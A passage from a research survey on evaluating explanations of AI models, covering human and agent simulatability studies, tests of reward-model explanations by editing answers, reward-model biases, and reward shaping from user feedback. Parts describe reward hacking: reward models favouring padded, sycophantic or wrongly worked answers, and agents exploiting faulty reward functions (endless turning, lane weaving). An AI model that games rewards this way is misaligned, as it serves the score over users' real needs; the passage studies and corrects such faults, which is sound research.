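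The rule for interpreting LIME scores is probably simple. LIME fits a linear model, so a positive score for length suggests that a longer item would cost more. With SHAP, a positive score only means that the current length contributes to a high price, and a longer item might still be cheaper. In pilot studies, Chen and colleagues gave participants a detailed definition of importance scores, and many misread it as saying that a positive score for length means the price will rise with length. The researchers shortened the definition so that people would learn from the feedback instead. Some participants with LIME may still have succeeded because their first guess about the meaning of "importance" happened to be right. An agent starts without such a guess, so its performance cannot show whether people will misread an explanation in a way that helps or harms them.

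Some explanations may mislead people. People shown SHAP explanations scored 41.4% in counterfactual reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval wholly below the 50% expected from guessing. In data debugging, the interval for people who saw no explanations was also wholly below 50%. They may have learned false rules from the 15 training questions. All the agents in these two tasks scored above 50%, so an explanation that misleads people could look merely uninformative in a SimEvals test.

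### Human studies with a control condition

The human results for forward simulation come from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020). Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests with trained undergraduates and collected 2,166 responses, covering five kinds of explanation on census data and film reviews. In the forward test, participants first study 16 examples with the model's outputs and predict its outputs for new cases, which serves as the control. They then study the same examples with explanations and predict the same new cases again.

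Participants in this test do not see explanations of the new cases, because some explanations would reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, includes its own prediction of that output. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always gave the true answer would therefore score 50%.

They also ran a counterfactual test, in which participants predicted the output for a changed version of a case they had seen. In this test, the explanation of the original case stayed visible in the second round.

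Only two gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points from a baseline of 70.7% across both tests on census data, and a method that shows the most similar known example raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. No method clearly helped with film reviews. Even the two significant gains are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if no explanation helped. Practice may also account for part of the gains, since no group repeated the test without explanations.

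These details weaken the match with SimEvals. The 81.9% for people with LIME combines forward and counterfactual tests. In forward tests alone, across both kinds of data, LIME's gain of 5.7 points was not significant. The SimEvals agent, by contrast, is given the explanation of the case it has to predict, including LIME's own prediction, which it can copy. Chen and colleagues also trained agents on the LIME weights alone. After 16 examples, these agents were right 86.3% of the time, against 82.3% for agents without explanations, a difference within the margin of error. The agents and the undergraduates did different tasks, so forward simulation adds little to the evidence from the other two.

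In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people more help but found no improvement in prediction. Their 173 participants tried to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. During training, participants could edit a review and see how the model's output and the highlighted words changed. Each person saw the outputs for about 225 versions of the reviews on average. When the model was BERT, an early language model, participants without explanations predicted its output correctly 57.1% of the time, and the groups with explanations averaged between 55.7% and 60.5%. None of the differences was significant. For LIME, one of the explanation methods, the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about five percentage points.

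### Information that only one reader can use

Arora and colleagues also tested a linear model with one weight for each word. The explanation consisted of these weights, so a program with the full list could reproduce every prediction by adding. People who had seen weights during training predicted the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. To do better, they would have had to remember the weights of many words and combine them in their heads.

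The same happened with a linear model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT. It matched BERT's output on 88.2% of a large set of reviews, but people who saw its weights and its 20 strongest words for each class did no better at predicting BERT than people who saw neither.

Those people had still learned some words that would push BERT's output one way, though they could not work out the combined effect of all the words in a review. Participants also had to edit test reviews to make BERT less confident in its original classification, without changing the guest's experience. People who had seen the weights and the strongest words reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2 for the control group. An evaluation that scores only predictions, whether by agents or by people, would not detect what they had learned.

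Trained models can also do poorly with information that people use easily. Chen and colleagues repeated the furniture task with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. It scored 48% with LIME and 16 training examples, while people averaged 69% after 15. It reached 99.6% with 64 examples. LightGBM requires at least 20 examples on each side of a split by default, which probably explains why it learned nothing from 16. A researcher who gave this agent as few examples as people get would have concluded that LIME doesn't help.

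In data debugging, the network's score also depended on how it combined the cases in a question. The original design, which adds up its results for each case, scored 99.8% with SHAP and 100 cases per question. A design that joins the results end to end scored 57.9% and needed 4.5 times as much training data to catch up. People looking at a scatter plot may notice something odd at age 38 without any such training.

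The form of an explanation affects people in ways these agents do not capture. In the pilot studies, participants struggled with furniture described by three or more features, so Chen and colleagues reduced the number to two. Their method also does not cover how to choose plots and wording. For explanations of language models, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that the choice of evidence and its presentation both affect how well a reader can predict the model.

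### Language models as readers

A language model knows what words mean and can follow written instructions, so it might be a better substitute for a human reader than a network trained from scratch. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared language models with 28 volunteers. In the human study, GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions and explained its answers. Readers then predicted its answers to changed questions, such as one about a sports car instead of a car. The volunteers worked on 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions.

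With explanations, the average accuracy of a weaker language model rose by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, though these averages also include explanations from two other models. The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 correct answers out of 700 that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

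Some of the gap may come from scoring. The paper reports how often the language models guessed, which suggests they could decline, while the volunteers guessed every time. If declining counted as an error, explanations could have raised the models' scores by making them guess more often.

On the questions the volunteers answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. This is weak evidence that the model and the volunteers read explanations in the same way, because a model that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 63% of the time would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

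The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can mislead people. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this how GPT-4 would judge police officers. The paper presents this as a case in which a persuasive detail did not determine GPT-4's next answer. A model that stands in for human readers would need to make such mistakes too.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which tested no people, found another problem: language models can often predict a classifier's output without using the explanation. The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a reader that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet language models that saw only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's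 errors, presumably because the same cases are hard for both.

Explanations added little. In one task, a classifier sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "professor" and "scholarship", which counted against that class. The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" stops language models from relying on the names, but the explanations that then scored best simply revealed the name behind each label, which gives no information about how the classifier works. The paper recommends including such an explanation as a baseline, testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using tasks that language models cannot easily solve themselves. The models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step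 reasoning, so larger models may make better use of explanations. Three of the four models agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions, so a ranking that holds across several language models may reflect what the models have in common rather than what people would find useful.

### Screening explanations before a user study

Some researchers treat it as settled that trained models agree with people. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, describe a positive correlation between simulatability and human evaluation as established, and use a trained model to estimate how useful explanations are to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* makes the same assumption. To support using a model in place of human readers, Sun and colleagues cite work by Danish Pruthi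 and others, who trained student models with explanations. But according to Chen and colleagues, the human study in that work gave significantly different results from the student models. In 2021, Arora and colleagues, including Pruthi, wrote that they knew of no automated measure shown to correlate with any human measure of an explanation's quality.

Chen and colleagues make the more modest claim that agents should inform user studies, not replace them, and that an agent's accuracy is not a forecast of human accuracy. Researchers need only a rough ranking to choose explanations for a study. This argument holds for discarding explanations. If a network cannot find the answer in an explanation after 1,000 examples, people are unlikely to find it after 15, unless they have relevant knowledge that the network lacks. A high score is weaker evidence that an explanation will help people. The word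 weights in Arora and colleagues' study would have passed such a screen easily, but they did not improve people's predictions.

Even discarding an explanation method requires care, because the ranking of methods can change with the details of the task. With the strongest version of the missing-age error that Chen and colleagues tried, agents scored 100% with both SHAP and GAM. With the weakest, they scored 81% with SHAP and 59% with GAM. A researcher who ran only the weakest version might have dropped GAM, although people in the user study did about as well with GAM as with SHAP.

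The savings also depend on how many explanations there are to compare. Chen and colleagues paid each participant $2.50, so testing one more explanation on 20 people cost $50 in wages. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on seven groups, or roughly $570 each. At these prices, a team with four candidates could test them all on people. Screening is more valuable with dozens of candidates, such as the 30 sets of weights that Wehner and colleagues compared, but many of them will have similar scores, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. The proxy-human model's correlation of 0.60 is a reason to test counterfactuals from Monte Carlo search on people before testing random ones, but it gives little guidance on which of several similar sets of weights people would learn from best.

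## Training an explainer on a reward model's reactions to edited answers

The studies so far judged an explanation by how well a reader could use it. A researcher can also test an explanation of a reward model without a reader, by changing an answer in a way that should affect the score according to the explanation and checking whether the score changes.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to train an explainer, a language model that reads two answers and writes reasons why a reward model scored one higher. The explainer learns from the reward model's reactions to the edited answers, so no person has to mark the reasons right or wrong. For one reward model, this training raised the share of reasons that passed the test from 32% to 48%. The reasons became more faithful, meaning closer to what the reward model responds to. But a reward model can respond to the wrong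 things, so even a perfectly faithful reason may describe a preference that no person shares.

### Explaining a preference by editing the answers

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start with 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrites the higher-scored answer to make it worse in that respect and the lower-scored answer to make it better. The reward model then compares each edited answer with the original version of the other answer. If the preference flips, they call the edit a counterfactual, in their stricter sense. If the preference stays the same, they call it a semifactual.

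In one example, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Making the higher-scoring answer vague lowered its score but left it ahead of the other answer, while making it encourage cheating put it behind. This suggests that, for this pair, harmful content affected the reward model's preference more than vagueness did.

On two datasets of short answers, the method found a preference-flipping edit for both answers in 69% and 80% of comparisons, compared with about 20% for random edits by GPT-4o. On a third dataset, with answers of about 800 words, it succeeded in only 33%. The researchers could partly check whether the explanations were right, because one of their three reward models had been trained on the dataset about harmful requests. Edits that made an answer more harmful flipped that model's preferences especially often.

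The edits also revealed some odd preferences. When GPT-4o edited polite replies to be less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell" into questions like "What do you mean?", and some reward scores rose. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs and tested five reward models on them. The models scored the rude version higher in 15% to 75% of pairs.

This method needs 30 edits for every pair of answers and can only find preferences related to the 15 attributes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that a leading reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing, a bias that a researcher would be unlikely to list in advance.

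### Edits that change too much

Language models rarely change only what they are told to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that this can badly distort the results. They added typos to only the film reviews that started with a vowel, altering 30% of the words in each. Then they asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews so that they no longer started with a vowel. GPT-4o did so, but it also corrected the typos.

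In one case, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing these two numbers would conclude that starting with a vowel costs an answer 2 points, although the reward model was almost certainly reacting to the typos. Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the review a second time, so that it starts with a vowel again. The typos stay corrected, and the score is again −5.6. The comparison between the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as it should:

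effect of the attribute = score of the rewrite that has it − score of the rewrite that lacks it

The researchers average this difference over many answers. The average is right if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting and their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. Neither condition is certain to hold, but as the researchers added more typos, the method kept giving an effect near zero, while the estimate from single rewrites got steadily worse.

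The correction also matters for real reward models. Reber and colleagues found that length affects rewards much less than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests, and they think "length bias" may be largely an artefact of such comparisons. Some bias probably remains, since Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, still report problems with length in five high-quality reward models.

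### From tested reasons to training examples

He and colleagues wanted an explainer that needs no edits once it is trained and no fixed list of attributes. They first had GPT-4o write reasons for 4,825 pairs of answers that the reward model had scored, and trained a smaller language model to imitate them. These reasons are guesses about a reward model, unlike the rationales that people write for their own choices. The next steps test such guesses and train the explainer on the results:

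1. For each of 4,000 pairs, the explainer writes four sets of reasons, and the researchers remove duplicates.
2. A language model checks that the behaviour named in each reason is present in the higher-scored answer and absent or weaker in the other. It also marks the relevant phrases.
3. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
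4. The reward model scores both edited answers. A reason passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
5. The reasons that pass become the preferred training example for that pair. An equal number of reasons that did not pass become the rejected example.

For example, someone asks what colour red and blue make. The reward model scores a tidy answer with numbered points at −0.66 and a chatty one at −1.80. One reason the explainer gives is that the tidy answer uses direct wording instead of conversational filler. Making the chatty answer more direct raises its score by 0.48, and adding filler to the tidy one lowers its score by 1.20, so the reason passes.

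The last stage of training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected outputs without fitting a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the reward with the logarithm of how many times more likely an output has become since this stage began, multiplied by a constant, here 0.1. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred reasons and halved that of the rejected ones, the two values are 0.07 and −0.07. The formula then gives the preferred reasons a 0.53 probability of being preferred, up from 0.5 at the start. Training keeps raising this probability, and the small constant allows the explainer to move far from its starting point.

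### What the training improved

He and colleagues tested explainers for three reward models. Each explainer wrote three reasons for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows the results for explainers built on Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. "Two-way success" is the share of reasons that moved the score as predicted in both directions.

| Reward model | Measure | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
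| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | Two-way success | 35.57% | 32.33% | 48.44% |
| | Preference prediction | 74.56% | 73.56% | 91.56% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | Two-way success | 35.00% | 27.14% | 41.43% |
| | Preference prediction | 79.22% | 60.78% | 86.19% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Two-way success | 38.11% | 37.96% | 42.86% |
| | Preference prediction | 76.89% | 78.47% | 86.84% |

The explainer improved on every measure and overtook GPT-4o, which had supplied its first training examples. Larger explainers did no better on FsfairX. RM-Mistral-7B had the smallest gain in two-way success, about five points. He and colleagues repeated that training with three random seeds, and the explainer beat GPT-4o by 5.6 to 6.8 points each time. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the advantage looks real, though modest.

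The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. Even after training, more than half of the reasons fail, and some of the 48% that pass will do so by luck, because any change in the predicted direction counts, however small. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests. Useless reasons may pass even more often than that, because the researchers chose one answer for its higher score, and a careless edit is more likely to damage a high-scoring answer than to improve it. Testing made-up reasons in the same way would show how much of the 48% is luck.

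The test also compares each edited answer with the original, without the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues recommend. Requiring both additions and removals to pass gives some protection, because an editing model that polishes everything it touches makes additions pass too easily but makes removals harder to pass. A false reason can still pass if the edits improve one answer and damage the other.

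An edit meant to change one feature of an answer can change others too. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "Why are waves always on land?", and the reason being tested is that the better answer invites the user to say which type of wave they mean. The editing model added such an invitation to the worse answer but also deleted an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. That answer's score rose by 2.47, and the deletion may have contributed much of the increase. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.31. Two language models rated the paper's edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing the right thing and little else, but one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits.

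The figures for preference prediction depend on another stand-in for human readers, a language-model judge. The judge reads the user's prompt, both answers in random order and one reason. It then picks the answer that would score higher if that reason were the only criterion, or declares a tie. The prediction counts as correct if the judge picks the answer that the reward model scored higher. Nobody checked whether people given the same reasons would make the same choices.

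The task is also easier than a simulatability test on new cases, because the explainer knows which answer won when it writes the reason. It can help the judge by naming anything that only the winner has. For the question about colours, "uses numbered points" would identify the winner even if the reward model ignored numbering. The higher-scored answer is often visibly better, so the judge could sometimes guess right without a reason, but the study has no condition that measures how often.

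Part of the rise from 73.56% to 91.56% may have little to do with the reward model's reactions. Every preferred training example had passed the check that the winner shows the behaviour more clearly than the loser. If reasons that failed this check were among the rejected examples, DPO trained the explainer to name clear differences between the answers, which is what the judge needs. Comparison with an explainer trained only on the results of that check would show how much the edits and scores add. Two-way success is better evidence of faithfulness because a reason can pass only if the score moves.

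For Jiang and colleagues' attributes, He and colleagues report a two-way success of 21.05% and preference prediction of 74.47% on FsfairX. In this comparison, GPT-4o chose three of the 15 attributes for each pair. The original method edits along all 15 and uses the scores to find which ones matter, so the low two-way success doesn't measure how well that method works. It mostly shows that a broad word like "clarity" is a poor guide to what to edit.

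### A faithful explanation of a bad preference

One of the paper's examples is a pair of wrong answers to the algebra problem 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. RM-Mistral-7B scored one answer 4.81 and the other 2.39. The higher-scoring answer works through numbered steps and concludes that v is 24, while the other is a short answer that v is 4, with a stated confidence of 95%.

The explainer gave three reasons for the preference, and all of them passed the test in both directions.

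| Reason | Change when added to the short answer | Change when removed from the long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the solution step by step | +1.31 | −3.59 |
| Restates the equation first | +0.72 | −0.47 |
| Simplifies each step before the next | +0.80 | −1.00 |

This explanation is excellent by the standard of the test. The reward model does seem to reward visible working, whether or not it is correct. The long answer adds 24 to both sides and gives the result as 2v = 48, when it is really 2v + 26 = 24. The third reason describes this false step as simplification. A reader who saw only the reasons might well conclude that the model rewards careful mathematics.

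The test cannot detect this problem because it relies only on the reward model's output. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' method found edits that flipped the reward model's preference about equally often whether or not the original preference matched the human label. For comparisons about harmful requests, it found them in 71% of cases that matched and 67% of those that did not. Because explanations are just as available when the reward model is wrong, they are useful for finding faults, but someone still has to recognise the fault.

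No people read the explanations in He and colleagues' experiments, including those in the appendices. Language models rate the quality of the reasons, predict preferences from them and assess the edits. The only human judgements are existing preference labels, which the researchers use when they look for biases with the explainer and correct them.

### Using the reasons to correct a reward model

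To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers for each reward model and kept reasons that met two conditions. The reason had to pass the two-way test, and the reward model had to disagree with the human label for that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the reasons. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six habits that can raise a score without improving the answer:

- padding the answer with repetition
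- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding neighbouring topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- attaching precise figures for uncertainty

The explainer's training included some hints, although He and colleagues present the six habits as discovered without predefined categories. Its first training examples were reasons written by GPT-4o, whose instructions listed possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence. At least three of the six closely match that list.

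The human labels are also a rough filter. A person may reject an answer because of a factual error while the reward model favours it for its clear steps. The reason "gives clear steps" then meets both conditions, even though the person may like clear steps too. GPT-5.5 determines whether that reason goes on the list of biases.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o add one of the habits to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. If a person preferred A to B, they should also prefer A to a padded version of B, so the new pair needs no new human judgement. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen answer was still better and that only the rejected answer had the habit.

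For FsfairX, this produced 811 pairs, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. A control version trained on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. They tested all versions on RewardHackBench, a benchmark from *HARVE* (2026) that pairs good answers with ones that exploit weaknesses of reward models, and on JudgeBench, which tests general ability to judge answers.

| Reward model | Extra training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBench |
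| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | None | 70.22 | 58.57 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.77 | 59.43 |
| | With targeted pairs | 77.84 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.22 | 63.51 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.22 | 61.60 |
| | With targeted pairs | 78.70 | 62.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | None | 76.94 | 70.69 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.56 | 71.47 |
| | With targeted pairs | 77.97 | 70.29 |

FsfairX improved by 7.62 points on RewardHackBench, but the control improved by 4.55, so only about three points can be credited to the targeted pairs. The scores by category are consistent with a test set of 967 pairs, on which FsfairX would beat its control by about 30 pairs and Skywork by four. The paper reports one result for each version, although it reports repeated training runs for the explainer. The evidence that the targeted pairs help is therefore reasonable for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B and close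 to nil for Skywork, which started with the best score.

RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.33 points on JudgeBench. Its control lost 1.91, so the additional training in general probably caused the drop, rather than the targeted pairs.

These benchmarks do not show whether the corrected reward models agree better with people on these habits. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for a similar correction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used the double rewriting from *RATE* to produce pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average.

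Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on pairs whose rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, and average disagreement fell to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did, so training them against these features moved them further from human preferences.

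The same could happen with the six habits that He and colleagues found, since some people may want a precise figure for uncertainty or like an answer that repeats the details of their situation. A human check is not expensive. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgement for most features and collected 300 judgements on each, so testing all six habits at that rate would cost $1,800 in wages.

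## Predicting a user's feedback from trajectories the user has explained

People can also explain their own judgements to train a model that predicts what they would think of new behaviour. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) propose one such method, ITERS, in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*. A user marks behaviour they dislike and names the part of it that mattered. A program turns each mark into thousands of similar examples, and a neural network trained on them then penalises the behaviour in the user's place.

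In three simulated tasks, ITERS corrected a faulty reward function using an average of 3 to 123 marked trajectories. But a program simulated the user, and in two of the tasks its explanations contained the full definition of the unwanted behaviour. The researchers ran no comparison without explanations, so the experiments don't show whether explanations saved effort. The few tests of similar methods with people are small. In one, explanations produced better results from the same half hour of human time. In another, they helped about as much as a mathematical adjustment that requires no human time.

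### How ITERS learns from marks

ITERS suits people who have written a reward function that produces behaviour they don't want. In each round, the agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and the user then watches the ten runs that earned the most reward under the current reward function. These runs show what the reward function encourages, so they are a good place to look for faults.

The user marks where the unwanted behaviour begins and ends, and can explain the choice in one of three ways. A feature explanation names the part of the state that mattered, such as a car's speed. An action explanation names the actions that mattered, such as steering into another lane. A rule is a condition that a program can check, such as whether the speed changed more than three times.

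A program then makes 10,000 variations of the marked trajectory, keeping the important part and randomising the rest. From these variations, a neural network called the shaping model learns to predict how many times the user has marked such behaviour. In the next round, the agent trains on a combined reward:

reward = R_env(current state and action) + λ × R_s(last few states and actions)

Here R_env is the original reward function, R_s is the shaping model's prediction, and λ is the weight on the user's feedback. Gajcin and colleagues describe the prediction as a count of marks, which is positive, but also say that more marks bring a larger penalty, so the formula needs either a minus sign or counts stored as negative numbers.

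The simplest task shows why the count matters. An agent on a five-by-five grid has to reach a goal. The faulty reward function gives 1 for reaching it, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. Walking to a goal three steps away therefore totals −2, while turning on the spot totals 0, so the agent keeps turning. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the shaping model predicts the counts exactly. After one mark, each further step of turning reduces the reward by 0.1, so turning becomes worse than walking only after more than 20 steps. After three marks, each step reduces the reward by 0.3, and seven steps are enough.

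The shaping model stands in for the user at every training step after the first round, almost a million steps in the grid task. Gajcin and colleagues report how the trained agents behaved but not how accurately the model predicts marks on new trajectories, so its accuracy cannot be compared with the proxy-human model's correlation of 0.60.

### One marked trajectory and its variations

In the highway task, a car drives on a four-lane road among other vehicles, and the user dislikes more than two lane changes within five steps. The state consists of 25 numbers. Five describe the car: whether it is present, and its position and speed along and across the road. The other 20 describe the four nearest vehicles in the same way. If the car is in lanes 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 over five steps, the user marks the trajectory and names the car's position across the road as the reason.

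The program shifts those five positions by only tiny random amounts and fills in the other features at random. In one variation the car is going much faster, and in another it has a vehicle right beside it. All 10,000 variations get the same label as the original, which pushes the shaping model to associate the label with weaving. Without the explanation, the model would have a single example containing 125 numbers, any of which might be the reason for the label.

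Many of the variations are physically impossible. The car's sideways speed is also randomised, so the car can move from lane 2 to lane 3 with a sideways speed of zero. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their randomisation is simple and hope to generate more realistic variations. The shaping model's examples of unmarked behaviour come from real runs by an agent trained on the original reward function, so the model could partly learn to recognise marked trajectories by how unrealistic they are. ITERS reduces this risk by also raising the count of any earlier trajectory that matches a marked one in its important part, which gives the model some realistic examples of unwanted behaviour.

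The 10,000 variations also don't include the same weaving one lane over, in lanes 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2. If a car can move at most one lane per step, 90 five-step sequences include more than two lane changes. The shaping model may generalise from some of these to others, but a user might have to mark many.

### Three tasks with a simulated user

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS with a simulated oracle, a program that gives feedback in place of a person and has more exact information than a person would. Many oracles consult the true reward function, but this one used a written definition of the unwanted behaviour in each task. It marked trajectories that fitted the definition and attached the same explanation every time.

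| Task | What the reward function left out | Explanation | Rounds | Best λ | Average number of marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 50 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Highway | A cost for changing lanes | The car's position across the road | 50 | 2 | 123.33 |
| Inventory | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in seven days | 30 | 0.5 | 4.34 |

With the best λ, agents in the grid and inventory tasks performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward function. In the highway task, lane changes fell to the level of an agent trained on the true reward function. The researchers plotted lane changes because agents trained on the faulty and true reward functions hardly differed in overall performance. The highway result is therefore little evidence of how safely the car drove.

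The choice of λ made a large difference. In the highway task, values of 0.5 and 1 failed to reduce lane changes enough within 50 rounds. In the grid task, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because a strong penalty also discouraged good actions. Gajcin and colleagues tried three or four values per task and chose the best by comparing the results with an agent trained on the true reward function, which a developer would not have. A real user would also have to give feedback in every trial run, but the paper counts only the marks from the best run.

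The number of marks depends mostly on how much information the explanation contained. In the inventory task, an agent buys and sells stock, and the program generates random weeks with more than five orders, so a single mark covers every way of ordering too often. But a user who can state this rule doesn't need ITERS, because a developer could subtract a penalty whenever the rule applies, with no marks and no neural network. The same is true of the rule about four turns in a row. The explanation left much to learn only in the highway task, where the oracle marked 123 trajectories and the program turned them into about 1.2 million examples. The highway result is a better guide to how many marks it takes to correct behaviour that users recognise but cannot define.

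Counting marks also leaves out the time spent watching the agent. At ten runs per round, a user would have watched 500 runs of the grid task to make three marks. They could stop once they were satisfied, but they would have to watch some good runs first.

The researchers could have tested whether the explanations helped by having the oracle mark trajectories without explaining them. They argue that comparison with earlier methods is impossible because those methods assume that feedback agrees with the reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) has since addressed the same problem with plain comparisons. It, too, adds a learned correction to a faulty reward function. Each comparison usually pairs a run of the agent trained on the current reward function with a run of a reference policy, which may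 be mediocre. Training keeps the correction close to zero for pairs that the original reward function ranks correctly. When the original ranking is wrong, training favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one.

This method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch, though its labels were also simulated. Correcting a faulty reward function therefore does not require explanations. Testing both methods on the same tasks, with equal viewing time, would show whether explanations reduce the human effort needed.

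### When the explanation is wrong

The variations are labelled correctly only if nothing outside the marked part affects the user's judgement. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner marks a fast run that nearly hit the vase, and names speed as the reason because that is what she noticed. ITERS keeps the speed and randomises the distance from the vase. The shaping model then gets 10,000 examples in favour of Rule S, including fast runs that stay well clear of the vase. Her mark alone would have been compatible with both rules, but the mistaken explanation makes it strong evidence for the wrong one.

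Incomplete explanations are probably more common. A passenger may dislike weaving only when another car is close, but mention only the lane changes because the traffic was obvious to anyone watching. If one in ten of 10,000 variations has a car close by, the other 9,000 have the wrong label. An agent trained on them might avoid lane changes it should make, such as moving over to let faster traffic pass.

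Later feedback cannot easily correct a wrong explanation. Users of ITERS can mark only what they dislike, so they cannot report that a penalised trajectory was fine, and the trajectory counts never go down. A wrong explanation also raises the counts of earlier trajectories that share the part it marks as important.

The simulated user in these experiments never gave a wrong explanation, so the experiments cannot show how much damage one would do. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a related method. A language model reads an instruction to a robot arm, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and decides which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. One version of the reward model sets the numbers judged irrelevant to zero. The other still receives them, but training penalises it if random changes to them alter the reward.

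When the relevance marks were correct, both versions beat a model given only the instruction. When the marks came from the language model and contained errors, the version with the penalty kept its advantage, but the version that deleted numbers did poorly. The penalty is only one part of the training objective, so demonstrations that contradict a wrong mark can outweigh it. In ITERS, a wrong mark is much harder to outweigh because there are 10,000 variations for one real trajectory.

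Missing a relevant number is more dangerous than marking an irrelevant one, because the omission teaches the reward model to ignore something that matters. Marking an irrelevant number only leaves the reward model with more to learn. For clear instructions about a single object, the language model found all the relevant numbers, but about 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Given vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers.

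Hwang and colleagues also trained reward models on 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, who guided a real robot arm by hand according to assigned preferences. They used each reward model to choose a trajectory, then measured how far its true reward fell below that of the best available trajectory. Correct relevance marks reduced this shortfall by 59.4% relative to the model that only read the instruction. The language model's marks reduced it by 44.8%, so errors in the marks removed about a quarter of the benefit.

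*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) creates new examples more cautiously. A person compares two items and says which features mattered, and a program swaps the other features between the items. Suppose the person prefers a mushroom with values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2), and says that only the first feature mattered. The program then adds a new pair, (0, 2) and (10, 1), with (0, 2) preferred. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce 31 new comparisons, one for each possible swap.

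Swapping avoids some wrong labels that randomising could produce. Someone choosing between two green mushrooms has no reason to mention colour, even if colour matters to them. Swapping green for green changes nothing, but random colours could change which mushroom they prefer. However, swapping relies on people mentioning every difference that matters to them. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that people may judge an object as a whole. Someone might prefer footballs to basketballs, for example, without caring about colour or bounciness. In their study with people, asking about features as well as overall preferences did not significantly increase labelling effort.

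### Marking the steps that mattered

A method from Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, uses explanations without creating any new examples. The person compares two partial trajectories of up to 50 steps and marks the steps in each that were important to the choice. The reward model then learns from both the choice and the marks:

total loss = preference loss + 0.25 × annotation loss + 0.23 × structural loss

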